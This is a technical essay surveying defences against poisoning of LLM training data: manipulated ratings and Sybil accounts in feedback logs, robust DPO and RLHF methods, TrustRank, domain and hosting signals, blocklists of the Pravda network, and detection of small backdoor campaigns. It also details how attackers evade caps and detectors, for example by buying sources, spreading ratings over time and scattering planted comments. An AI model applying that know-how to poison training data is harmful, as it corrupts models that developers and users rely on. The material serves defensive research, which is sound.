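The simulations cover only the core model. X also looks for accounts that repeatedly rate the same notes together, and it recalculates scores without the most active 0.1% of raters. Another rule requires at least four helpful ratings from each side, but this does little to stop a group that already has accounts on both sides.

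Four of the study's seven authors work on Community Notes, and the study led X to add another check. X recalculates each note's score using only ratings it requested from contributors, and holds the note back if the new score differs too much from the original. If X asked a random 1% of accounts about each note, an attacker would need 100 times as many accounts, which would cost about $3,000. A chatbot's developer could likewise compare volunteered ratings with those from a random sample of users.

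Hiding a good note may be easier than promoting a bad one. In *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025) ran X's published algorithm on simulated ratings and found that 5–20% of raters could suppress the helpful notes they targeted. When about 12% of raters marked down every helpful note, even without coordinating, the algorithm published no helpful notes. It normally removes raters who often disagree with the consensus, but the raters marking notes down had already shifted the consensus.

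Bridging also loses a lot of honest information. With only honest raters, and as few ratings per note as on the real site, the algorithm left more than 40% of the helpful notes unpublished. In a test where everybody rated every note, it missed only 1.3%.

### Preference training with false labels

Robust methods for preference training are designed to keep the model close to the one that clean data would have produced. The version of DPO that Yang and colleagues presented in October 2026 relies on the same property as their attack, which is that the effect of reversing each label can be calculated in advance. This effect is larger when the two answers differ more. The method deletes the K pairs whose reversal could have the largest effect, whether or not anyone has altered them. A softer version keeps those pairs but gives them less weight.

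The guarantee assumes the same simplified model with fixed features as the analysis of the attack. It also assumes that training stays within a limited region and that the attacker reversed no more than K labels. The distance between the resulting weights and those from ordinary DPO on clean data is then at most

(B + K × δ / (N − K)) / μ

N is the number of pairs, B is the error from deleting honest pairs, and δ is the largest possible effect of reversing any remaining pair. The constant μ measures how firmly the remaining data fixes the model's weights in the direction with the least evidence.

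In the main experiments, Yang and colleagues reversed 48,000 of 160,000 training pairs (30%) and measured how far the model's choices diverged from those of a model trained on clean data. When the attack reversed the highest-impact pairs, which are the same pairs the new method deletes, the divergence was 0.155 for ordinary DPO and 0.018 for the new method. Against an attack aimed at a particular target model, deleting pairs reduced the divergence by only 9.3%, from 0.130 to 0.118, when both versions also held the model close to its starting point. When fewer labels were reversed, the defences sometimes did more harm than the attack.

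*Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues, 2024) assumes a stronger attacker, who can change both the answers and the labels in a share ε of the data. Its method fits a reward model, drops the share ε that fits worst, and repeats both steps. It then trains the main model on cautious estimates of the reward.

If the data covers every relevant kind of answer well, the remaining error grows roughly in proportion to ε. With weaker coverage, it grows with the square root of ε, so cutting the false share from 1% to 0.01% reduces the error limit tenfold instead of a hundredfold. Without full coverage, the developer also has to know ε in advance, which is unrealistic when a campaign is trying to stay hidden. Some loss is unavoidable. For the related problem of learning from numerical rewards, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (*Corruption-Robust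 Offline Reinforcement Learning*, 2021) proved that the worst-case loss grows at least in proportion to ε.

#### Raters who exaggerate

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) examines whether a rater can gain by misreporting their preferences. It shows that under an existing method, one dishonest rater can make the result almost arbitrarily bad by claiming a very strong preference about a feature nobody actually cares about.

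With *k* raters, any method that prevents such gains entirely (a strategyproof method) achieves, in the worst case, at most 1/*k* of the best possible average satisfaction. This follows from a classic voting theorem, under which such a method must either always follow one particular rater or choose between two fixed options.

Kleine Buening and colleagues therefore accept a small incentive to lie. They estimate a separate reward model for each rater and take the median of each weight across raters, again with cautious estimates. Their method assumes that the model can adjust each feature of its answers independently. It also needs many comparisons from every rater, because the incentive to lie shrinks only with √(*d*/*n*), where *d* is the number of features and *n* is the number of comparisons per rater. With the 384 features in Yang and colleagues' experiments, each rater would have to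 make 38,400 comparisons to reduce that term to 0.1, and few chatbot users would make even a hundred.

Other results depend on what raters can misreport. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) shows that RLHF approaches a strategyproof vote on each issue if raters can change only which answer they choose, not how strongly they seem to prefer it. *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2024) considers raters who report probabilities and want the system to adopt their own report, and finds that even taking the median of the reports gives them a reason to lie.

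None of this protects against Sybil accounts. In a majority vote between two answers, no voter can gain by lying, but someone who controls 51 of 101 accounts still decides the result.

The methods differ in what they tolerate:

| Method | Share of false data | Can it all concern one subject? |
|--|--|--|
| Deleting high-impact pairs | Up to a limit K that the developer sets; 30% in the main tests | Yes, but the guarantee weakens for rare subjects |
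| Dropping the worst-fitting data | Any known share ε, with an error that grows with ε or its square root | Yes, but the guarantee weakens for rare subjects |
| Median of separate reward models | No set share, since the guarantee covers one rater's incentives; over half of the raters can control any median | Yes, but each rater needs enough comparisons on that subject |

### Why a low overall share doesn't protect a rare subject

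As with planted web pages, the share of false ratings on a subject matters more than their share of the whole feedback log. If 500 of a log's million ratings are false, they make up 0.05% of the log, far less than the 30% in Yang and colleagues' tests. But if all 500 concern a subject with only 100 genuine ratings, they make up 83% of the ratings on that subject. A method that drops the worst-fitting data would then tend to drop the genuine ratings first.

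The guarantees weaken for the same reason. Both error limits for false labels depend on how much evidence the data contains about the feature of the answers it covers least. If one pair in 10,000 bears on that feature, Yang and colleagues' limit can be about 1,000 times looser than if one pair in ten does. These guarantees are weakest against a few hundred false ratings on an obscure subject, like those in the MIT experiments. Yang and colleagues' guarantee also doesn't cover records that an attacker adds.

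Caps can respond to this if they apply to sources and topics as well as accounts. A source is something that many accounts share and that costs money to replace, such as a block of phone numbers or a payment method. Suppose the 500 false ratings come from 500 accounts but only five sources, while the 100 genuine ratings come from many sources and all oppose the false claim. If each rating pushes the model by one unit, the caps have these effects, with limits invented for illustration:

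| Rule | False ratings counted | Genuine ratings counted | Net push towards the claim |
|--|--|--|--|
| No cap | 500 | 100 | 400 |
| One rating per account | 500 | 100 | 400 |
| Also at most ten per source | 50 | 100 | −50 |
| Also a total weight of 20 per topic | 6.7 | 13.3 | −6.7 |

An attacker who pays for 50 sources can defeat the source cap. The topic cap would still limit the net push on the model towards the claim to 13.3 units, or to 20 if there were no genuine ratings. It is the only one of these limits that works no matter how many accounts and sources the attacker buys.

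An attacker can get around a per-topic cap by spreading a claim over several topics if the developer defines them narrowly. If the topics are broad, a campaign can flood one with ratings and leave genuine ratings almost no weight. The cap also stops honest users from correcting a real mistake quickly, so a developer should collect trusted ratings on any topic that reaches its limit.

### Sincere minorities

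Any of these limits can also silence honest people with unusual views. Members of a small language community may share one phone company, care about the same few topics and agree with one another, so they can look much like a coordinated campaign. A source cap would discard many of their ratings, a median would not reflect their views wherever they were outvoted, and bridging would require support from people who may not understand their concerns.

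Choosing whose ratings count can change the outcome considerably. When Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) removed the most inconsistent raters from preference data in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, the majority's judgment of harmfulness reversed for 18.6% of prompts. They were filtering for inconsistency, not unpopular opinions, but a filter for suspected fakes could have effects just as large.

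Leaving out the caps wouldn't protect minorities either. When few people rate a subject, the people a campaign outvotes are often the minority with the most at stake. In the example above, a source cap lets the 100 genuine raters outvote the 500 fake ones, who would otherwise win.

A system that gives different people different results can avoid much of the conflict between groups that want different things. *Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* (Christiano, 2016) proposes a protocol for users who must repeatedly decide whom to deal with. It limits the damage from each malicious user, and this guarantee holds for every group of honest users at once, even groups with incompatible tastes. DSybil also keeps trust separate for each reader. A language model that gives everyone the same answer can't satisfy two groups who want opposite answers, though it can describe the disagreement.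 *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) recommends explicitly modelling differences between raters, partly because an attacker can exploit a method that learns only the average.

Developers can also recruit raters directly from a minority group and count their ratings outside the caps on volunteers. This costs money and lets the developer decide which groups deserve it, but a small group can then be heard without having to outnumber fake accounts.

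## Applying these signals to web corpora and feedback logs

Limits on sources and topics work only if a developer can tell which accounts or pages belong together. Most methods for finding such groups come from work on review sites and social networks, where the operator sees who rated what and when. A developer who trains on users' ratings holds similar records, but one who trains on a web crawl has mostly text and web addresses.

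### What a developer can observe

The table matches each kind of evidence on a review site with its nearest equivalent in the two kinds of training data.

| On a review site | In a feedback log | In a web crawl |
|--|--|--|
| Account | Carries over: the user's account, with its age, device and payment method | Weaker: the domain, or its registrant, who can hide behind a privacy service |
| Target | Weaker: the topic of the prompt, which software has to infer | Weaker: the claim on the page, which software has to infer |
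| Rating | Weaker: the vote, usually the only one on that answer | Weaker: the page's stance on the claim |
| Time | Carries over: the time of the vote and the rest of the session | Weaker: the crawl date, which may be long after publication |
| Shared reviewers | Carries over if accounts rate several topics: users who rated the same ones | Weaker: domains that share hosting, certificates or links |
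| Verified purchase | Missing, though a paid subscription comes close | Missing |

Feedback logs don't identify a common target the way product reviews do, and this is the biggest loss when applying these signals to them. Two reviews of a kettle carry the same product number, but two prompts about one company's debts may not share a word. Software has to group prompts by meaning, and its mistakes will split up a campaign or mix honest users into it. The gap between one person's rating and everyone else's, which was informative on Yelp, also can't be measured when each answer gets a single vote.

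The feedback column is based on analogy, because CopyCatch, SynchroTrap and FRAUDAR were tested on likes, logins, follows and reviews. A log of chatbot ratings has a similar structure, but those tests don't show how many honest users the methods would flag in one.

A crawled page has no account attached, and a comment under a newspaper article is collected as part of the newspaper's page. Dates are unreliable too, because they reflect the crawler's schedule as well as the author's. According to DFRLab, the number of pages on Pravda's English-language site grew much faster than the number in Common Crawl's archive.

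The crawl does contain links, however, and Common Crawl publishes a map of the links between hosts. A host is the part of a web address that names the site, such as en.wikipedia.org.

### Link spam and TrustRank

Search engines have long had to deal with fake networks of websites. The PageRank algorithm considers a page important if other important pages link to it, so spammers created thousands of pages that all linked to the one they wanted to promote. Gyöngyi, Garcia-Molina and Pedersen (2004), in *Combating Web Spam with TrustRank*, proposed a defence that relies on good pages seldom linking to bad ones:

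1. Rank sites by how much of the web a reader could reach by following their links, and have a person check the top ones.
2. Divide one unit of trust equally among the sites that pass, called seeds.
3. Let every site pass on 85% of its trust, in equal parts, to the sites it links to. Give the seeds a fresh 0.15 units to share.
4. Repeat step 3 about 20 times, then rank all sites by trust.

This resembles SybilRank, with links between websites in place of friendships. Gyöngyi and colleagues illustrate it with seven pages, two of which are seeds:

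| Page | Quality | Pages that link to it | Final trust |
|--|--|--|--|
| 1 | Good | None | 0 |
| 2 | Good (seed) | 1 and 3 | 0.18 |
| 3 | Good | 2 and 6 | 0.12 |
| 4 | Good (seed) | 2 | 0.15 |
| 5 | Bad | 4 | 0.13 |
| 6 | Bad | 5 | 0.05 |
| 7 | Bad | 5 | 0.05 |

The method wrongly ranks page 5 above page 3 here because a single good page links to page 5, and it wrongly gives page 1 no trust because no page links to it.

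For a full test, the team used 31 million sites from the search engine AltaVista. They checked 1,250 by hand and kept 178 as seeds. They then divided the ranking into 20 groups and examined a sample of 748 sites, 18% of which were spam. The top five groups contained almost no spam, but the ranking was much less useful lower down. A cut-off after the tenth group kept 55% of the good sites, but 14% of the sites above it were spam, compared with 18% of the whole sample.

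About 43% of the 31 million sites had no incoming links, so TrustRank could not separate the good ones from the bad. A search engine can put such sites at the bottom of its results, but someone building a training corpus has to keep or drop them, and dropping them can remove useful text. In *Hubs or Fringes*, Badoni, Chen and Wang (2026) trained models with 1.4 billion parameters on different mixtures of well-connected and poorly connected hosts. Models trained on an equal mixture averaged 41.4% across 23 tests, compared with 39.8% for a random selection. Text from the poorly connected hosts, which included a small dance-film company and a personal writing site, helped with factual knowledge. Using a score similar to PageRank gave no improvement. The tests measured how useful the text was for training and did not check whether it was honest.

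#### Trusted pages that link to propaganda

Good pages also link to bad ones more often than TrustRank assumes. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) counted 1,907 links from 1,672 Wikipedia pages to 162 of the network's sites. TrustRank would limit the damage, because a site that links to many others passes little trust to each. But it treats every link as an endorsement, and many are not. DFRLab also found 153 Community Notes on X that cited the network, most to debunk it.

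A campaign that attracts links may gain more frequent crawling as well as trust. Common Crawl decides what to download mainly by harmonic centrality, according to *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data* by Ostendorff (2026), who works at the foundation that runs the archive. This measure is higher for hosts that other hosts can reach in few steps. DFRLab suspects that Common Crawl began to archive far more of Pravda's English-language site in November 2024 because its bot had assigned the domain a higher value.

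#### Predicting credibility from links

In *CrediBench*, Kondrup, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested whether links can predict a site's credibility. They built monthly maps of 45 to 51 million domains from Common Crawl and tried to predict expert ratings, from 0 to 1, of 11,520 news domains.

| Evidence | Average error |
|--|--|
| None (always predicting the average rating) | 0.167 |
| Links | 0.128 |
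| Text | 0.118 |
| Links and text | 0.111 |
| Links and text from more than one month | 0.107 |

Links were informative, but adding them to the text improved results only slightly. In a second test, which classified domains as reliable or unreliable, a model using both links and text was about 84% accurate. That figure mainly measures phishing detection, because about 650,000 of the labels came from phishing datasets and fewer than 5,000 from misinformation datasets. A version trained only on misinformation was 47% accurate across all types of domain, which is worse than always choosing the more common label.

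Kondrup and colleagues also dropped domains with fewer than three links, which would often exclude the new sites an attacker opens. Research on fake reviews has the same gap, since many tests leave out accounts with short histories.

### Domain ownership and hosting

A defender can also look for domains with a common owner. Registration databases and public certificate logs show who registered a domain, which company hosts it, and which other domains share its security certificate. The defender could link domains that share these details and treat each chain of linked domains as a group, as SynchroTrap does with accounts.

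Each of these details is ambiguous. In *Identifying Disinformation Websites Using Infrastructure Features*, Hounsel, Holland and colleagues (2020) found that news companies often use one certificate for all their publications, but some cheap hosting providers also put many customers on a shared certificate. Two sites with the same certificate may have the same owner or only the same hosting provider.

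Hounsel and colleagues tested whether the registration and hosting of a single site, rather than a group of domains, could show that it was disinformation posing as news. Their classifier used 33 features, including the domain's age, the company that registered it, and whether its name contained a word such as "herald". On about 550 disinformation sites, 550 genuine news sites and 550 others, its AUC for disinformation was 0.95.

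The researchers then ran the classifier for five days on 1.3 million websites. Of 100 sites it labelled as disinformation, only five were. The researchers consider this accurate enough for a person to review the flagged sites, and two of the disinformation sites they found were previously unreported. But a developer who automatically removed every flagged site would lose 19 other sites for each disinformation site. Disinformation is much rarer on the web than in the training data, which partly explains why so few of the flagged sites were disinformation. The classifier may also have learned to tell offline sites from live ones instead of disinformation from news, because most of the disinformation sites it trained on had gone offline, while all the news sites were still running.

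Some of these features take money or time to fake. To get an old domain, an attacker has to register one years ahead or buy one from someone else, and a patient attacker can do either. The most informative feature was a news-related word in the domain name, which disinformation sites use to look credible to human readers. A site that only has to attract crawlers doesn't need such a word.

### Checks on dataset snapshots

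A dataset publisher can release a manifest that lists a cryptographic hash for every document, much as some image datasets publish hashes. The manifest protects the data only against changes made after collection. If a page was already poisoned when the crawler collected it, the manifest will contain a valid hash of the poisoned page.

*Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026) tests this limit in a system that retrieves building regulations for a language model. Excluding documents not on the manifest kept all poisoned passages away from the model. The attack still partly worked because the system had already extracted short descriptions from the poisoned documents, and the filter did not cover those. The manifest also could not distinguish a poisoned new document from a genuine new amendment, and new amendments are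 what users of such a system most need.

By analogy, developers should check web pages before having a model rewrite or summarise them, because the rewritten text will have new hashes. But this test involved retrieval, not training.

Comparing snapshots from different dates could catch some planted text that a manifest misses. If a moderator deletes a planted comment within a few weeks, a developer who keeps only text that appears in several monthly crawls would never train on it. But this rule would exclude a lot of text from a general crawl. Only 49% of the domains in Kondrup and colleagues' data for the last three months of 2024 appeared in all three months, so the rule would exclude every page on the rest, including legitimate sites that the crawler had not revisited. It would also fail to remove an attacker's pages if they stayed online.

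A less demanding way to use old snapshots is to look for hosts that suddenly become prominent. Ostendorff found that hosts' centrality rankings changed little over time, with correlations of at least 0.85 between releases up to about 15 months apart. A host that climbed quickly would stand out, and a person could check where its new links came from. This is similar to looking for a burst of reviews, but a site can also become popular legitimately.

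### Blocklists and other source-level filters

Most pretraining data filters don't account for who published a page. Ostendorff reviewed the pipelines behind several large open corpora and found that their quality filters use only the page's own text. The exceptions he names are category-based domain blocklists and collections that start from links shared on social media.

The second approach is easy to manipulate. OpenWebText, a widely used corpus of this type, collected pages linked in Reddit posts with at least three upvotes, a threshold an attacker can meet with almost no effort.

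Several builders use a blocklist called UT1, from a university in Toulouse:

- *FLUX* (2026) describes a pipeline that rejects every domain on the list, whatever the category. This removed 0.26% of the tokens.
- According to *Olmo 3* (2025), blocklists taken from two earlier corpora removed roughly 1% of the pool of web pages for Dolma 3.
- *The Lucie-7B LLM and the Lucie Training Dataset* (2025) describes a corpus that leaves out addresses on UT1. To respect publishers' wishes, it also leaves out sites that have no robots.txt file or that use the file to bar Common Crawl's bot.

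Lucie's second rule is reasonable for copyright, but it could make a corpus easier to poison. Many publishers use robots.txt to bar the bot, while the Pravda network uses it to invite crawlers.

The blocklists sort sites by type of content and don't show which sites have the same operator. In *Octen-WebGR* (2026), which presents a search model, the developers screened its web addresses against UT1's lists of adult, malware, phishing and similar sites, and against a separate malware list. These lists and a check for addresses containing personal details removed 2.6% of the addresses, mostly adult sites. The screening removed the site the user wanted in 1.2% of searches for a particular website, but this isn't a false-alarm rate because the developers meant to remove most of those sites.

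#### Blocklists from investigators

A list compiled by investigators is better for filtering out influence campaigns. CheckFirst, a Finnish company that works with DFRLab, maintains a public dashboard of the Pravda network and has published its data. A developer could use a few hundred domains from that data to remove tens of thousands of pages. False alarms should be rare because people have examined these domains. DFRLab recommends this kind of audit for archives such as Common Crawl.

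Someone has to discover a network before its domains can be blocked, and its operators can keep opening new ones. Blocking a domain also doesn't remove its claims from other sites that have repeated them, including Wikipedia articles that cite the network.

Language models can't yet reliably rate the credibility of new domains. *Can temporal article-level credibility signals improve domain-level credibility prediction?* (2026) gives examples in which a Llama model judged unfamiliar sites by their names, or gave a site a low rating because it had no information about it. In Kondrup and colleagues' tests, GPT-5-mini declined to rate 20% to 40% of domains when it had no web search and about 5% when it did. Web search would help with a new site only if someone had already written about it.

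#### What developers disclose and what filters remove

Developers reveal little about how they screen web corpora and feedback logs. In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) surveyed 55 technical reports for their methods of removing harmful content from pretraining data. They found no description of such filtering for ten models, including GPT-4, Claude and DeepSeek-V3, and they note that newer reports tend to be vaguer.

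They then ran seven filters on samples of Common Crawl and counted how many mentions of well-known people each one removed. A quality filter that favoured text similar to OpenWebText removed 44.6% of the mentions of Western men and 33.1% of those of Western women. A list of offensive words removed far fewer, but took out a larger share of the mentions of women (4.2%) than of men (2.3%). These results show that a filter can change who appears in a corpus without anyone intending it, but none of the seven filtered by source, so they don't show what a domain blocklist would wrongly remove.

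These disclosures concern harmful or low-quality text, not poisoning. Dolma 3 is unusual in having a published estimate of how much planted text gets through. Graf and Hajishirzi, who led the study behind that estimate, both contributed to Olmo 3. People who try to poison crawlers disagree about whether they will succeed. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) examines online discussions of tools that feed crawlers corrupted text and code. In 11 threads people asserted that the output gets past pretraining data filters, and in 16 they expected the filters to remove it.

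### A campaign of 40,000 pages compared with 250 scattered ones

Most of these methods need a group large enough to notice, such as the 40,000 archived pages of Pravda's English-language site. The 250 documents that Souly and colleagues used to plant a simple backdoor might not form a noticeable group if an attacker placed them on 250 unrelated sites owned by other people, for example as comments.

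| Signal | 40,000 pages on one site | 250 pages on 250 unrelated sites | How well researchers have tested the method |
|--|--|--|--|
| Owner and hosting | The same for every page | Different honest owners | Live trial on single sites; grouping sites rests on analogy |
| Incoming links | Those the campaign can attract | Those of the honest sites | Tests on web spam and on news sites' credibility |
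| Blocklist | Removes everything once someone has identified the site | Would remove 250 honest sites | In use, mainly against adult and malicious sites |
| Growth | From 37 pages to 40,000 in a year | One new passage per site | Analogy with bursts of reviews |
| Copied wording | Visible if the site repeats itself | Visible if the attacker reuses text | Routine use in corpora to remove duplicates |
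| Repeated claim or trigger | Visible | Visible in principle | Test on shop reviews; use on a crawl rests on analogy |

Only the signals in the last two rows, copied wording and a repeated claim or trigger, help identify the scattered pages. An attacker with a language model can avoid copied wording, but the claim or trigger has to recur for the attack to work.

A small campaign is hard to find among billions of pages because so many honest groups of pages are the same size. A monthly crawl of 2 billion pages could be divided into 8 million groups of 250 pages. If software sorted the pages into such groups by meaning and wrongly flagged one group in a thousand, it would flag 8,000 honest groups along with the planted one. A campaign of 40,000 pages is easier to find, partly because few honest subjects are that large. The same crawl would contain only 50,000 groups of that size, and the same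 error rate would produce 50 false alarms.

A developer is more likely to find planted comments by searching the raw crawl before filtering it. At the survival rate that Graf and colleagues measured, an attacker would need to plant about 6,300 comments in the crawl for 250 to reach the corpus, so the developer would be looking for a group about 25 times as large. This works only for developers who keep the unfiltered crawl and can afford to search it. It also doesn't help against an attacker who has tested each text against public filters so that most of the texts survive.

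Preventing poisoning through comments may be simpler than detecting it. Software that extracts text from web pages could leave out comment sections, which Graf and colleagues found on only 3.4% of pages. The corpus would lose genuine discussions, and attackers could still use press releases, guest articles or expired domains, but those generally cost more than a comment. Excluding comments is still worthwhile because Graf and colleagues estimate that planted comments could affect more documents than Wikipedia contributes to Dolma 3 (0.067% of the total).

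### 200 false ratings from one account or from 200

The 200 false ratings in the experiments by Hillel and colleagues would have the same effect on training whether they came from one account or 200, but they would leave very different evidence.

| Signal | One account with 200 ratings | 200 accounts with one rating each | How well researchers have tested the method |
|--|--|--|--|
| Ratings per account | Far above normal | Normal | Tests on reviews |
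| Limit of one rating per account | Leaves one rating | Leaves all 200 | Follows from the rule itself |
| Shared targets | Not applicable | None beyond the one subject | Tests on likes, follows and reviews |
| Devices, phone numbers, payment | One set | Shared unless the attacker pays for separate ones | Tests on shop reviews and social networks |
| Repeated prompts | Visible | Visible unless the attacker rewords them | Analogy with similar reviews |
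| Rest of the session | Nothing but ratings on one subject | Little or nothing else | Analogy with new reviewer accounts |
| Number of ratings on the subject | 200 more than normal | 200 more than normal | Analogy with bursts of reviews |

SynchroTrap, CopyCatch and FRAUDAR would miss or barely detect the 200 accounts, because the group is too small or shares only one target. An operator of a feedback log could lower their thresholds, but would then flag more honest users who happen to care about the same thing.

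The main advantage of feedback logs over a web crawl is that they come with account records. If the 200 accounts used ten phones, the operator can see that they shared devices, but a crawler can't see which devices posted 250 comments on other people's sites. Prices for account verification show that an attacker can buy separate phone numbers cheaply, and AI agents can fill each session with plausible questions about recipes or homework. Both add to the attacker's costs, but neither expense is likely to stop a campaign of this size.

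The number of ratings on the subject is harder to disguise, because the campaign needs all 200 to count. How clearly they stand out depends on how many honest ratings the subject gets. Suppose the attacker spreads the 200 ratings over 100 days and honest ratings arrive independently at a steady rate:

| Honest ratings in 100 days | False share of all ratings on the subject | Standard deviations above normal |
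|--|--|--|
| 10 | 95% | 63 |
| 1,000 | 17% | 6.3 |
| 100,000 | 0.2% | 0.6 |

False ratings cause an obvious increase in the number of ratings on an obscure subject, where few honest ratings oppose them. The increase is hard to see on a popular subject, but the honest ratings probably outweigh the false ones. An attacker therefore can't easily find a subject where the campaign would be both unopposed and hidden. The same reasoning applies to web pages, since 250 new pages are conspicuous on a subject that only 50 pages discussed before.

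This test requires the developer to define subjects narrowly. If software files questions about an invented animal under "animals", the 200 ratings are too few to notice among 100,000 others. Narrow subjects give the developer far more to watch, and many will surge for legitimate reasons, such as a product launch or a news event. A surge is therefore a good reason to keep the ratings on that subject out of training until trusted raters have checked a few of the answers, but not to ban anyone.
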